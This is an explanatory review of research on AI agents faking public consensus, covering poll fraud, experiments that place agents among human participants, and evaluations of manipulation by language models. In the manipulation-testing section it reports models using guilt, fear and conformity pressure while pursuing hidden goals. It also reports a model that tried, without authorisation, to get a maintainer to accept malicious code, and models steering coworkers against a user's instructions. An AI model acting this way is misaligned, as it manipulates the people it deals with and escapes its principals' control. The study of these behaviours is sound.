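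This would have stopped the student who submitted 7.7 million comments. It wouldn't stop people from renting out their credentials or letting an AI agent use them, though an attacker would need a willing person for each fake participant. The issuing body would also have to be trustworthy, since it could refuse credentials to some people or create extra ones for itself. Anyone unable or unwilling to get a credential would be excluded, so a regulator might still accept comments without one but leave them out of the count.

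Requiring pollsters to disclose their methods does not at first put respondents' privacy at risk, and it kept Median out of the main averages. AAPOR (2026), the American association of survey researchers, advises journalists to ask about methods, especially when a result is surprising. The Wedgewood case shows that a forger can answer such questions too. FiftyPlusOne now plans to meet pollsters in person or by video and may examine individual responses, because AI tools make convincing paperwork easier to produce. However, individual responses can identify people. In the office example, a file listing each person's age, department and opinion of the rule would let the manager identify many of its opponents.

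### Which measure suits which question

Polls are still reliable for detecting large majorities, because if a share *c* of the responses is false, the result can be wrong by at most *c*. In Andre's survey of 125 countries, 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight global warming, while the average guess was 43%. False answers alone could produce that 26-point gap only if at least 26% of responses were false. Agreement between firms that recruit respondents in different ways would be even stronger evidence, because one group of fake accounts is unlikely to get into all of their samples. Two polls from the same volunteer panel could include the same fake accounts.

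An online poll of volunteers is unreliable when opinion is nearly even or when trying to detect a 2-point rise in support since last year. Probability samples are less vulnerable to AI respondents, but ordinary sampling error still prevents them from settling such questions. Surveys of what people think others believe (*q*) need the same caution, since false respondents can distort them as easily as surveys of people's own beliefs (*p*).

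Regulators can still learn from consultations about arguments or local problems they had overlooked, which is useful even if an AI model wrote the comments. But consultations don't show what share of the public agrees with a comment, and they didn't before language models either.

A small group can often poll its own members, whose views no national poll will show. The office already knows who its 100 staff are, so it could give each of them one identical slip of paper, let them vote in private, and have a supporter and an opponent of the rule count the slips together.

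## Experiments that put AI agents into human groups

Records of influence operations include what AI agents posted, but not what readers came to believe about majority opinion. Experimenters can ask participants what they believe and randomly assign who interacts with the agents. In several experiments so far, one person chatted with a few agents and knew they were AI. Other researchers have mixed people and agents in one group without revealing who was who.

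### Several agents and one person

Agreement among three agents that run on the same language model is weak evidence, much like three comments from one colleague. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people still respond to the number of agents. In the study, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which they knew were AI. The agents opposed the participant's view on one topic and supported it on the other. Everyone read the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of speakers differed, as when Weaver's students read three statements from either one homeowner or three.

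When the agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did, but 20% of participants who faced five said they had felt pressure to agree, compared with 12% of those who faced three and 3% of those who faced one. One participant compared the group of five to a high-school clique.

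Participants did not report more informational influence from several agents than from one, so the extra influence was mostly normative in Deutsch and Gerard's terms, even though the agents could do nothing to participants after the chat. Song and colleagues suggest that five opposing agents seemed pushy and provoked resistance. With about 30 people per group, the difference between three and five agents could also be chance, and three agents had a clear effect on only one of the two topics. Some of the pressure may also have come from the agent that hosted the chat, which some participants remembered pointing out that all the others agreed.

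Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, always used three agents and varied how many of them opposed the participant. Each of the 127 participants chatted with the agents for four rounds about a factual claim and four rounds about a question of values. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, only one did. In the third, one agent opposed the participant from the start, and the other two switched to its side in the third and fourth rounds.

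On factual claims, participants who faced three opponents changed their opinions soonest and most, by 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more than those who watched the agents change sides. On value questions, the changes were smaller and less consistent. But these figures ignore the direction of change, so someone who hardened their view by 20 points counts the same as someone who gave way by 20. On the measure that includes direction, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

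Some participants hardened their views, finding the agents repetitive or scripted and suspecting coordinated pressure. Others, who had two agents on their side, dismissed those two as "yes-men" and took the lone dissenter more seriously because it seemed more independent. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so this independence was an illusion. The experiment had no condition with one agent or none, so the arguments alone may have caused part of the change.

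A single AI voice can sometimes produce nearly as much conformity as a human majority. In an experiment with 165 people in Russia, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put some participants in a video call with six accomplices who all gave the same unpopular answers to moral dilemmas. Others heard a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI system, give those answers with or without a reason. On an index where lower values mean more conformity, participants averaged 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. A single AI can't look like a majority, so its influence must have come from its arguments or its apparent expertise. Agents that argue well in a forum would have some of that influence too, regardless of what readers concluded about the majority's views.

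### A norm among agents

Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, asked participants about norms directly. The 29 participants talked with five agents, which they knew weren't real people, about giving to the charity Save the Children. For about half of the participants, the researchers matched the agents' ethnicity, gender, age and occupation to the participant's. The rest talked with agents that had different identities from theirs.

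Participants with matching agents gave higher ratings than the other participants for both the descriptive norm (6.2 against 5.3) and the injunctive norm (6.5 against 5.4). They also raised their average donation, which came out of their $5 payment, from $0.23 to $1.04. The others' average rose from $0.16 to $0.38, which could be due to chance. If the difference holds in larger samples, invented people who resemble their readers will influence them more than those who don't. That would fit Geber and Stahel's finding that people's intentions were more closely linked to the norms of their own circle.

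It is less clear whose norms the participants were rating. One item was about feeling pressure "when the agents in my group are donating". Someone who has just watched five agents argue for giving can correctly say that giving is the norm in that chat without believing that more people give to charity. The experiment also had no comparison group without agents, so it can't show how much participants would have given after only reading about the charity and answering twice.

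### Conventions in mixed groups

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which people could also influence one another. Like Centola's groups, these had to develop a shared convention. In each of 40 rounds, 24 players met in random pairs and each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more money the more similar the two were. Players knew that a partner might be AI, but not how many agents there were, if any. The researchers had told the agents to earn as much as possible, but not to promote any particular description.

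| Agents among the 24 players | Similarity of final sentences (1 = identical) | Who adapted more to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | Probably the agents |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | The humans |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | The humans |
| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | The humans |

Chen and colleagues interpret the results as three regimes, depending on the share of agents in the group. When there were only a few agents, they adapted to the humans and helped them agree. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted and the group agreed less. When they made up three quarters, the group agreed again, but on the kind of wording the agents favored. The group with three agents described the shape with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 agents used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

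According to the paper, agents that made up a third of the group contributed 60.7% of the final words. This isn't a plain share. For each word that lasted, the researchers counted its uses in the first three rounds after it appeared, and calculated

*s* = *a* / (*a* + *h*)

where *a* is the number of uses per agent and *h* the number per human. Equal influence per head gives 50%. A score of 60.7% means that each agent used these words about 1.5 times as often as each human, so with 8 agents and 16 humans, the agents' plain share would be roughly 44%. That is more than their third of the group, but much less than a takeover. On the ideas behind the words, the agents' score was only about 36%, so each human had more influence than each agent. It reached 100% in the group with 18 agents.

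The agents' advantage seems to have come from their similarity to one another. Their first sentences were far more alike than the humans' were, and they changed less from round to round, so a human player kept getting much the same description from different partners. Eight agents running on a smaller, less consistent model did not disrupt the group in this way, and its final similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53. The outcome therefore depends on more than the share of agents.

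In a questionnaire afterwards, players were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, except in the group with 18 agents, where they were more willing. Players in that group also agreed less with the description their group settled on than players in the group with three agents did. A convention can evidently spread among people who don't much like it, but these players had a good reason to go along because they earned money by matching. Nobody asked them how many others liked the description, so the experiment can't show pluralistic ignorance.

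The biggest weakness is that the experiment tested each share of agents in only one group, and the last group contained six humans. Players in a group influence one another, so a group is closer to one observation than to 24. Centola and colleagues, by comparison, ran ten groups. A few stubborn players could have caused the poor agreement at 33%, although the similar result at 50% makes this less likely. Until someone repeats the experiment with many groups, the three regimes are best treated as a hypothesis.

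Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, asked participants for something close to a second-order belief. They arranged 25 statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease in a five-by-five grid, with slightly more saying yes than no. Each participant read the statements around one position in the grid, chose the one "this group would most likely agree with", and rewrote it to fit the group's views. The new version replaced the old one, and new participants repeated the process for eight rounds. Participants did not know which statements came from people and which from the language model Grok.

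The researchers scored each statement as 1 (yes), 0 (neutral) or −1 (no) and measured disagreement by the variance of the scores. The variance started near 1 and fell to 0.45 in a grid of humans and to 0.20 in a grid where half the participants were agents. In the mixed grid, "no" statements had once made up nearly half of the total, but none remained in the last round.

But the researchers ran each of these grids only once. They ran an all-AI version 21 times, and their confidence interval implies that final disagreement varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The gap between 0.45 and 0.20 is smaller than that, so it could easily be chance. The researchers also didn't record what participants themselves thought about red meat, so we can't tell whether participants' idea of the group's opinion had moved away from the opinions people actually held.

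### Writing tools that tilt posts

AI can also change the opinions people express publicly when it helps them write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. The models still changed the stance of the posts, and models from different companies mostly shifted it in the same direction. For example, they made posts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism.

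Suppose an office worker writes "I'm sick of the evening rule", and a writing assistant changes this to "The evening rule can be challenging at times". The worker accepts the edit because it sounds professional. If many opponents do the same, opposition will look mild although nobody has changed their mind. The main analysis covered only edits that left a post on its writer's side, so the edits change how strongly each side seems to feel but would not mislead a reader who counted supporters and opponents.

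To estimate the long-run effect, the researchers used a model in which people combine their original opinion with the opinions they see:

*x*(new) = *λx*(original) + (1 − *λ*) × (average opinion seen)

Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and *λ* is a person's stubbornness. The tool moves every post a fraction *k* of the way towards a fixed point. In the simplest case, where everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the tool's initial bias multiplied by

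(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*k*)

In a population with an average opinion of 0.40 and a stubbornness of 0.3, a tool that moves posts a tenth of the way towards 0.80 shifts the average post by 0.04 in the first round. Readers then move towards what they have read and write new posts, which the tool edits again. Repeated rounds multiply the initial shift by 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, so the average opinion ends up near 0.48.

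In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users letting the tool edit all their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. In the simple formula, a multiplier that large requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. Krueger and Clement's participants gave their own answers far more weight than that, though they were estimating other people's views, not revising their own. The tilt in the edited posts was measured, but its spread through a population was only simulated, without human participants.

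A platform can also bias a model's output through the instructions it gives the model. X's "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to supply context. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced it with the published instructions and gave it 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. For the pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it. For the pro-life posts, most claims supported the writer's side and only 4% opposed it. When the researchers removed one guideline, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. In their tests of editing, by contrast, Google's Gemma 3 had shifted posts in favour of abortion, so the direction of the bias depends on the model and its operator's instructions.

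### Weak and helpful effects

Simple signals from bots may do very little. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from accounts that either looked human or were openly labeled as bots. A short message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral sense, or announced that the user had won a lottery. Across 2,442 observations, the awards did not make people post more over the next 12 hours. Users who got a lottery award from a bot posted less than users who got no award, but the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so this difference could be due to chance.

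The experiment is valuable because it took place on a real platform, but an award does not indicate what most users think. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample may have been too small for nine conditions. The results give reason to doubt that contact with a bot is enough by itself to change behaviour, but they do not show what effect a false majority would have.

Agents can also correct people's mistaken beliefs. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people rated true and false political statements around the 2024 US election, then saw three responses and could revise their ratings. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants, while in the other group one came from a bot that had the right answer and adapted its argument to the reader. Ratings moved towards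 the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and by 0.10 without it.

About 70% of those who saw the bot chose to follow it at least once. Compared with the control group, people who saw the bot also chose to follow human participants with more accurate views. A bot's influence can therefore continue after its own message, by changing whose opinions people see next. The bot always argued for accurate views in this experiment, so the results don't show how well a dishonest version would have done.

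Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, used a bot to counter one-sided debate. In two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, small groups discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, the bot raised three arguments that nobody had mentioned. In the first experiment, groups with the bot covered an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. The increase was smaller overall in the second experiment.

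The researchers had expected the bot to make people feel better represented, but it did not. In the second experiment, participants in most of the bot conditions rated the discussion as less representative than the control group did. The study doesn't establish why, but an argument that nobody in the group holds may make a discussion more varied without making it more representative of the group.

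### What a label can do

One proposed remedy is to label AI-generated content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message carried a label crediting either an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or it had no label. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this increase by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so it probably removed less than a fifth of the effect. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The label in Vuk and colleagues' second experiment also did not significantly change the number of arguments people used.

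Other studies have found that attributing a message to AI does weaken it. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive. People can judge an argument persuasive without changing their minds, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies. But the 2026 review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites an experiment with 554 people that measured belief. Talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and the reduction was larger when participants thought they were talking to a human. Labels may matter least in the conditions Gallegos and colleagues tested, which were an "expert" AI and factual messages on little-discussed policies.

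If AI agents' comments are labeled, readers can leave them out of their estimate of what others think, even if they found the arguments convincing. Gallegos and colleagues measured support, confidence, perceived accuracy and willingness to share, but not participants' estimates of how many others agreed. Their result therefore doesn't show that labels fail to protect people from a false majority.

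The label's wording would matter too, because "AI-generated" also covers comments that real people asked a chatbot to write. A label saying that an account doesn't represent a real person would be more useful, but someone running a swarm has a strong reason to leave it off. The law may not require a label on ordinary posts either. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the disclosure duty in the European Union's AI Act covers AI-generated text only when its publisher is informing the public on matters of public interest. Even an accurate label might not remove all the pressure, because participants in Song and colleagues' study felt some pressure from agents they knew were AI.

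### From the laboratory to a real forum

Hidden agents on a real platform could have larger or smaller effects than these. The effects could be larger because people who mistake agents for members of their community have more reason to revise their idea of what the community thinks, and may also worry about what its members will think of them. But a forum user can scroll past the agents' messages, while someone in a paid study has to read them and often reply, so the effects could also be smaller.

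The stakes were also low, as in Centola's game. Participants had nothing to lose by calling a shape a triangle, and they were unlikely to lose friends over a chat about self-driving cars. The chats mostly lasted less than an hour, so we can't tell from them what a swarm would achieve over months, or whether its effect would survive everyday contact with real people.

The closest measures of second-order belief come from Feng and colleagues and from Gaubert and colleagues. But Feng's participants may have been rating the agents' norms, and Gaubert's team ran its mixed grid only once. None of these experiments compared people's estimates of a real community's opinion with its members' private views both before and after hidden agents joined the discussion.

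Getting consent for these experiments is difficult because people who know exactly where the agents are can't be fooled by them. Chen and colleagues and Proma and colleagues both told participants that AI might be present, but not where. This lets people consent to the study, but it also makes them suspicious of one another. In Proma and colleagues' experiment, 22% of the control group said they had interacted with a bot, although that group had no bots.

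## Existing tests of manipulation by language models

Before releasing a new model, some AI developers test how well it can influence people. Most of these tests involve one model and one person, so they can't show what a group of agents would do to a forum. But the researchers who run them have had to decide what counts as manipulation and how to measure it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

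*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it doesn't let them think the matter through.

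Tests also differ in what they measure. Capability is what manipulation a model can carry out when told to, propensity is how often it manipulates people without being told to, and efficacy is how much its attempts change people's beliefs or behaviour. Suppose the office manager gives a model access to the staff chat. If the manager asks the model to make the evening rule look popular and it writes convincing messages, it has the capability. If the manager asks only for quicker replies and the model starts telling people that everyone else answers in the evening, that is evidence of propensity. If the staff's average guess at opposition to the rule then falls from 30% to 20%, that drop measures efficacy.

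Statements about what other people think are harder to classify as rational persuasion or manipulation. If 70 of 100 staff dislike a rule their manager supports, a model that reports this figure and explains that it comes from a secret ballot is persuading rationally, because readers can check the source and decide how much the figure matters. The same true figure becomes part of a manipulation if the model adds that colleagues will remember who took the manager's side.

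A model that has been given the ballot result but still puts the number at 10 is deceiving people. But models also get public opinion wrong by mistake, as many did with Kamala Harris's popularity. To tell the difference, a researcher could check whether the model gives the right figure when a wrong one wouldn't serve any goal it has.

The hardest case is a model that truthfully reports that all four people in accounts like the rule but leaves out the other 96 staff. If the model chose that example to make readers think most staff agree, this is deception, because the definition depends on what readers are led to believe, not on whether the sentence is true. Fact-checking the model's messages would not catch this, just as it would not have caught the selective election news in the Pittsburgh experiment.

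### Google DeepMind's study

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants placed their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read a set of cards, and the rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Both the cards and the model promoted one side.

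In every chat, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In half of the chats, it was instructed not to invent information or deceive anyone, and in the other half, it was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. Participants then gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

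The table shows the share of people who changed sides, calculated from the published counts. It includes only people who started on the opposite side from the one the cards or the model promoted.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios. For public policy, comparing the last column with the cards gives

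(0.491/0.509) / (0.315/0.685) ≈ 2.1

which means that the odds of changing sides roughly doubled, although the share of people who did so rose by only about half. Because the cards were one-sided too, the figures show what a conversation added to one-sided reading, not the model's whole effect.

Behaviour changed less than beliefs. About 40% of people signed a petition for the model's side of a policy after talking to the manipulative model and 39% after talking to the other model, compared with 34% of those who read cards. The difference in donations could be due to chance. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results in another.

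In health, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may be because the health cards appealed to people more. They looked like reviews from focus group members, whereas the finance cards presented analysts' views and the policy cards summarised opinions supposedly found through a web search. If so, the invented opinions of ordinary people were about as persuasive as a conversation with an AI model. But the topics also differed in other ways, and participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable when it talked about health.

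### Counting manipulative cues

To measure how often the model tried to manipulate people, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every response in the public policy chats for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
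- false promises
- social conformity pressure
- false urgency or scarcity.

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. If cues occurred independently across responses, a chat with five responses would contain at least one cue about 84% of the time with the instructions (1 − 0.697⁵) and 37% with only the hidden goal (1 − 0.912⁵).

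Akbulut and colleagues call both rates propensity, but the 30.3% is closer to a measure of capability, because the model was following instructions. Even the 8.8% doesn't describe ordinary use, since the model was trying to persuade people. In separate conversations with simulated users, cues appeared in 64.5% of responses when the model was told to manipulate, in 22.3% when it was given only a goal, and in 1.9% when its task was to help the user decide. A goal alone therefore seems to produce a good deal of manipulation, even without instructions to manipulate.

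Using more cues did not reliably have more effect. In public policy, the model used cues in 3.4 times as many responses when instructed to manipulate, but the share of people who changed sides was only 3 percentage points higher. A rough calculation gives a range of −3 to 9 points for that difference, so it could be due to chance, but a modest effect is also possible. In finance and health, the instructions did increase some changes in belief, but Akbulut and colleagues did not count cues in those chats. Some cues were correlated with more belief change and others with less. These correlations don't establish what the cues caused, because a model may put more pressure on people who are already resisting.

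The counts are uncertain. The judging model was 94.8% accurate on clear examples that experts had labeled, but only 57.3% accurate on difficult examples that other people had labeled. Experts and laypeople also agreed poorly about which responses were manipulative.

Social conformity pressure is the cue most relevant to perceived consensus. The study defines it as pressing someone to conform to the norms of a person, a group or society. It was less common than appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt, so it made up at most a quarter of all the cues. The definition doesn't depend on whether the norm is real. "Seventy of your colleagues dislike the rule, so don't be the odd one out" would count as a cue even if it were true, while an invented claim that "a staff survey found that 10% dislike the rule" might match none of the eight cues. A low count would therefore not show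 that a model had told the truth about what most people think.

### True and false claims

Most experiments on norm messages gave people true figures, which left open how well false ones would work. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison for conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model's instructions allowed it to lie.

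The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. But arguments against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. That reversal provides some of the missing evidence on whether beliefs recover after a correction, though it concerns people's own opinions rather than their beliefs about norms.

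Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against the theory made those posts much more accurate, while arguments for it had little effect. If people hesitate to post what a model has misled them into believing, fewer others will see it and take it for a common view. An AI swarm doesn't depend on people to spread a claim, because its own accounts can post it.

Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. The same instruction might be less effective against a misleading selection of facts, such as the report about the four people in accounts.

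### Whether a model will try

Researchers can also count a model's attempts at persuasion without measuring whether they work. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduced one such test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models nearly always complied with requests to persuade someone of a controversial opinion or a conspiracy theory. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The GPT and Claude models complied with almost no requests on extreme topics such as radicalisation, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

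Compliance is different from propensity, since a model that obeys every such request may never try to persuade anyone unprompted. Refusals on extreme topics are also weak evidence of whether a model would refuse to help create synthetic consensus. A request for a friendly comment in favour of a local candidate looks harmless unless the model knows that 200 other accounts are posting similar comments.

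Other benchmarks look for manipulation in the model's own behaviour. DarkBench tests for behaviours such as flattering users or trying to keep them in the conversation, and *CogManip* (2026) tests for manipulation over several turns. According to *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), manipulation rates vary widely with the prompt and the scenario, and the models that manipulate most in one task don't necessarily do so in another. A single score for "manipulativeness" could therefore mislead a buyer or a regulator. Akbulut and colleagues add that a benchmark without human participants can't measure whether manipulation succeeds, and that simulated users may not respond as real ones would.

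The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has relied more on human participants, with over 80,000 across dozens of studies. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. It also describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried, without authorisation, to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The incident shows that a model can try to manipulate a real person to complete an unrelated task, though one incident doesn't establish how often this happens.

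### Company thresholds and European law

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The framework describes the threshold as exploratory and does not quantify "substantially". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment against it, with independent external testing.

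The threshold concerns changes "over the course of interactions with the model", and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes it as covering direct interactions between people and AI. Someone who reads ten invented comments and never replies has hardly interacted with a model in this sense. Google also argues against very costly security measures for such models, partly because society can defend itself against manipulation. Those defences presumably include people's ability to see that others disagree, but a swarm would try to hide that disagreement.

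In April 2025, OpenAI instead removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Google's document, and said it would address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Its report on Chinese accounts that posted about data centres came from such an investigation. These investigations can reveal how people use a model in practice, but only after they have started using it.

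Anthropic published measurements of its models' persuasiveness in 2024. Later, in simulations with models from six companies, it counted "steering a human coworker" against a user's instructions as a form of misalignment, meaning that the model pursues a motive of its own. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions manipulating humans as an ability that a rogue AI would need to copy itself out of a company's control. In China, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of serious risk.

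Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans uses of AI that distort the behaviour of a person or group through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both documents define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome, whereas their own study also counts failed attempts.

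Article 5 is relevant to swarms because it mentions groups, but its harm requirement could be hard to meet. If invented colleagues lead 50 people to answer messages in the evening, each person loses a little free time, and a court might not consider that significant harm. If they change only what staff think others believe, the ban may not apply yet because staff have not changed their behaviour.

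### What these tests leave out

None of these tests reports whether people changed their estimates of what others think. Suppose a participant in the DeepMind study opposes police use of facial recognition and thinks 60% of the public agrees. After the model argues that the technology is popular, the participant still opposes it but thinks only 30% agree. The study would record no change in belief, even though the participant now feels outnumbered.

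The petition would probably not reveal the change either. Participants could sign it anonymously, so someone who felt outnumbered had little reason not to sign. Each petition matched the participant's final opinion, and the study counted only signatures for the model's side. An opponent of facial recognition would therefore count as a failure for the model whether or not they signed the petition against it.

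In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of social pressure directly, but on models instead of people. They applied Deutsch and Gerard's distinction to six models and found that up to five conformed for normative as well as informational reasons. They warn that a few malicious users could exploit this to sway decisions made by groups of agents. Their results don't show whether the same models could make a person feel outnumbered.

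Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that testing one-to-one conversations only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. They also left out the use of models to produce content for influence campaigns, although every operation described by Meta and OpenAI used models this way. A model that manipulates people poorly in a private chat could still be useful to a swarm, since three agents swayed people in Song and colleagues' experiment but one did not.

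## Simulated populations as stand-ins for people

To test whether hidden AI agents can make a community misjudge its own opinions, a researcher would have to deceive real people, perhaps for months. Some researchers instead use a simulated population, which is a set of language-model agents that play the members of a human group in an experiment. The usual reasons, given by Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, are that simulation is cheaper and faster than recruiting people and allows experiments that would be impractical or unethical with them.

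To simulate an office, a researcher could write private instructions for 20 agents, telling 14 that they dislike the evening rule and six that they like it. The agents then take turns writing in a staff chat, where each sees all the earlier messages. Before and after the discussion, the researcher asks each agent separately for its private opinion of the rule and its estimate of how many colleagues dislike it. The researcher chooses the true share *p*, which would have to be measured in a real office. The researcher can also run the discussion a hundred times with one change, such as adding five invented supporters of the rule.

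In some simulations, the researchers' code sets how opinions change. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had pairs of agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. An agent that accepted its opponent's argument moved one point towards the opponent's view on a seven-point scale, and one that rejected it moved one point away. Opinions converged more easily when agents had more contacts in the opposing camp, as in older models of human opinion. But the two language models tested behaved differently in comparable networks, so the outcome also depended on the model.

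### A silent majority of agents

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, a study from August 2026, tests for pluralistic ignorance directly. It covers eight models and 100 scenarios, such as an order to return to the office or a neighbourhood plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. In each scenario, 16 of 20 agents privately opposed the policy. The agents first stated their private views, then held two rounds of discussion, each with eight randomly chosen speakers. A dissenter then announced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same, and two more rounds followed.

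A private opponent counted as conforming if their public statements were supportive or neutral. A cascade was a rise in open opposition of more than 30 percentage points after the dissenter spoke.

| Model | Opponents who conformed | The same without two of the instructions | Scenarios with a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
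| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

The first weakness is that the prompts told opponents to fit in and gave them reasons to think that most others supported the policy. The third column shows the results without those two instructions. Most opponents still conformed, and the paper concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction itself. However, the prompts also described who had endorsed the policy, in terms meant to discourage dissent, and this description seems to have stayed in. In the leaf-blower scenario, it included a warning that opposing the plan "could look like being anti-environment". The test therefore shows that the models conformed without an explicit instruction to fit in, but it doesn't show that they would conform without any pressure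 from the prompt.

The scoring is also crude. A program searched for words such as "oppose" and "concerns" on one side and "makes sense" on the other, and treated statements with neither as neutral. An agent that only asked how the plan would affect small landscaping firms could therefore count as conforming. When people labeled 100 of GPT-4o-mini's scenarios, they agreed with the program 82% of the time and found conformity in 70%, compared with the program's 58%, so the program may understate the effect for that model. But the private views were often mild. Opponents of the leaf-blower plan thought its goal was understandable but its timeline too short, so a polite public statement could have been honest. Running the same program on the private answers would have shown how many of those it also scored as neutral or supportive.

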